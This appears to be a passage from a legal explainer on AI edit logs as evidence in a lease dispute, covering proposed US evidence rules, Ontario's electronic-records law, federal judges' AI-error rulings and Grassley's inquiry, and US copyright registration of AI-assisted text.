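The landlord may still be able to use the drafter's note under the exception for business records, which covers records that people make at about the time of the event as a regular part of their work. A note from the day of the edit might qualify if the office routinely writes such notes, but one written after the tenant complained probably wouldn't.

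### Proposed rules for AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to some AI output presented without an expert. It isn't in force and may never be. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. A revised version would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, unless there is other strong proof, such as convincing validation tests.

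Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The rule would probably have little effect on an edit log, because an entry showing that an AI generated "thirty" isn't an expert opinion. It could matter a great deal to someone who has no log and wants to rely on a detector, because a detector's finding that an AI wrote a clause is the kind of conclusion an expert would otherwise give. According to the note to the revised draft, judges should consider what records the AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

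The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for evidence, including text, that may have been fabricated by generative AI. Someone who alleged fabrication would first have to present evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support such an allegation, including unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody, and known use of generative AI by the party offering the evidence. An accurate log of AI edits would prove that the landlord used generative AI, but it would also explain the edits, so the landlord should still gain more than they lose by having one.

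The committee hasn't approved the draft, partly because few such disputes have come up. Brinsa reports that 15 of 931 federal judges in a January survey had seen someone challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. That figure doesn't cover disputes over altered documents like the lease.

### How Ontario treats electronic records

Ontario's Evidence Act also sets a low standard for authentication, but it focuses more on the system that kept the record. Where the law would otherwise require an original document, a party can instead prove the integrity of the records system or show that reliable encryption protected the record. The landlord's hashes and signatures could therefore serve a purpose the statute recognises.

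The Act also presumes that a record is sound if the opposing party's system stored it, unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, a tenant who offered the landlord's own log as evidence would not first have to prove that the landlord's computers worked.

Ontario is moving ahead with specific rules while the American committee hesitates. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November.

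### Who proposed thirty days?

Once the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it, or the judge does if there is no jury. The table shows what each side could prove about "thirty". In the third row, the office has kept a copy of the file from the 85 seconds before the drafter corrected the number.

| Evidence | What the landlord could show | What the tenant could show |
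|---|---|---|
| Final file only | The signed lease has "sixty" | Nothing beyond what the agent remembers |
| Tracked changes, with the AI's edits under its own name | An "AI editor" inserted "thirty" and the drafter struck it out, if the names are genuine | A draft did contain "thirty" |
| Tracked changes, with the AI's edits under the drafter's name | Only the drafter's word that an AI made the change | The drafter's name is on "thirty" |
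| Signed edit log | The AI generated "thirty" when asked to tidy the sentence, and the drafter restored "sixty" | The AI also added "written", which nobody had requested |

The third row is the worst for the landlord because the file supports a false account. A jury could reasonably believe that the drafter had typed "thirty", proposed it and then withdrawn it.

The signed log would be much stronger evidence if the landlord couldn't have rewritten it. Even then, the tenant's lawyer could ask whether it was complete, and the log couldn't show what the agent told the tenant.

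Even proof of who wrote "thirty" might not affect the result. A draft that the landlord never sent isn't an offer, so the tenant couldn't have accepted it. Courts also generally refuse to let earlier drafts contradict a complete written contract, though they may consider those drafts if someone alleges fraud or a shared mistake. The landlord would probably win with the final lease alone. The log would mainly help by answering the accusation of a secret change before the parties spent much money arguing about it.

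The word "written" could lead to a closer case if the tenant had given sixty days' notice by phone. The log would show that the AI added the requirement for written notice, which would help the tenant argue that the landlord never cared about it. A court would still normally hold both sides to the words they signed. To have the lease corrected, the tenant would need strong evidence that both sides had agreed a phone call was enough.

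### Whether to keep full drafts

Besides a wrong number, the full drafting record of a lease might expose a lawyer's advice in a comment, a concession the landlord considered and rejected, or a prompt asking the AI to make it harder for tenants to leave. An opponent may present an abandoned sentence as evidence of a secret plan. Firms can lawfully avoid this by deleting drafts on a regular schedule, as long as they stop when they expect a lawsuit.

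But a firm can rarely be sure it has deleted every copy. If the file with "thirty" under the drafter's name survives in someone's inbox, the landlord will want the log to explain it. For leases and other documents that people may well sue over, keeping the full record is usually worth the risk.

Some precautions reduce the risk. Lawyers can give advice outside the document, and the software can store prompts separately from edits, so that the firm can withhold a privileged prompt and still hand over the changes. In federal court, a judge can order under Evidence Rule 502(d) that disclosing a privileged document in the case doesn't give up the privilege. Rakoff relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, so a business contract that stops the AI company from training on chats or sharing them would also strengthen a claim of confidentiality, although the AI still wouldn't be a lawyer.

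### Court orders with AI errors

Courts have had trouble with their own drafting records. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with errors after staff used AI. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain, and they replied in October through the courts' administrative office.

| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
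|---|---|---|
| Ruling | An opinion in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix, 30 June | An order pausing a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools, 20 July |
| Use of AI | An intern did legal research with ChatGPT, without permission | A law clerk used Perplexity as a drafting assistant |
| Original ruling | Removed from the public docket on 23 July; new opinion on 19 August | Replaced on 23 July |
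| Changes in the judge's office | A written ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting, and stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases cited |

According to Grassley (2025), the CorMedix opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, included quotations that didn't appear in the cases cited for them, and reported the opposite of some cases' actual outcomes.

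Grassley asked Neals to identify each AI tool and its version, explain precisely how staff had used it, and give the cause of every error. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both named the tool and explained that staff had mistakenly released an early draft that hadn't been through the usual review. Neither letter gives the tool's version, quotes a prompt, identifies the passages that came from AI, or mentions an edit log. The judges' offices may have kept more detailed records, but the letters don't describe them.

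An outsider who compared the original rulings with the replacements could see what the judges corrected, but not whether the AI or a person had introduced a particular error. Police reports that have only a first draft and a final version present the same problem.

Both judges said they removed the originals so that nobody would rely on them. The clerks' offices are keeping copies under their retention rules, but the public can find the originals on the dockets only because lawyers attached them to other filings. Grassley wanted the courts to restore them to the dockets. That seems right, because a prominent "withdrawn" label would warn readers without hiding what the court had issued.

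The docket entries at least showed that something had changed. Grassley complained that Neals's new opinion didn't mention the old one, but Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion".

The wider judiciary had issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, before Grassley wrote to the judges. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance recommends that staff independently verify everything an AI generates and consider whether to disclose AI use. The office's description doesn't mention keeping prompts or AI drafts.

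By September 2026, a judicial task force had made 30 recommendations and expected to offer more guidance within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to a judge interviewed in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The need for these policies is growing, since more than 60 percent of federal judges in a study had used AI in their judicial work at least once, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

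### Registering copyright in AI-assisted text

The US Copyright Office registers only what a person created. Since March 2023, it has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than minimal and exclude it from their claim. Material is roughly "minimal" if it would be too slight for copyright even if a person had written it. Single words and short phrases are too slight, so nobody would need to exclude the word "written" in the lease. A novelist would normally have to exclude an AI-generated page.

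In its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over current AI systems to make them the output's authors, however many times they revise the prompt. A person can claim their own expression that remains perceptible in the output, creative changes they make to the output, and their creative selection or arrangement of it. An author who asks an AI to polish a paragraph can therefore still claim any of their own wording that survives.

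The Copyright Office first refused to register *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a book that Elisa Shupe wrote with ChatGPT. In 2024, it registered her "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". The registration protects the way she put the book together, but not the AI's individual sentences, which other people could probably reuse.

An edit log can support each part of such a claim, although some entries are much more useful than others:

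| Log entry | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The author's text before an AI edit | Which human wording survives in the final version |
| The AI's output, before anyone changed it | What the author has to exclude |
| The author's later changes | Creative revision, if they go beyond minor corrections |
| Which AI passages the author kept, dropped or moved | Selection and arrangement |
| A prompt containing only instructions | Very little, under the Office's current view |
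| A prompt containing the author's own draft | Human expression that may survive in the output |

Recording the hours spent or the number of prompts doesn't help a copyright claim, because US copyright protects original expression, not effort. A percentage from an authorship tool doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show whether the author's changes were creative.

The Copyright Office doesn't normally ask applicants for a log. An author is more likely to need one when suing someone for copying, if the defendant argues that the registration covered AI text. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. The defendant can demand the log, which could show either that the author described the work honestly or that they knew an AI had written most of it.

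In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The applicant had named an AI as the only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough for that.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question more directly. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts and revisions into Midjourney, an image generator, to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused registration in 2023 because he wouldn't exclude the parts Midjourney had generated from his claim, and he sued in 2024. A ruling that such prompting can amount to authorship would make the prompts in an edit log much more useful as evidence, for text as well as images. Anyone whose claim depends mainly on prompts should check the case's status before applying.
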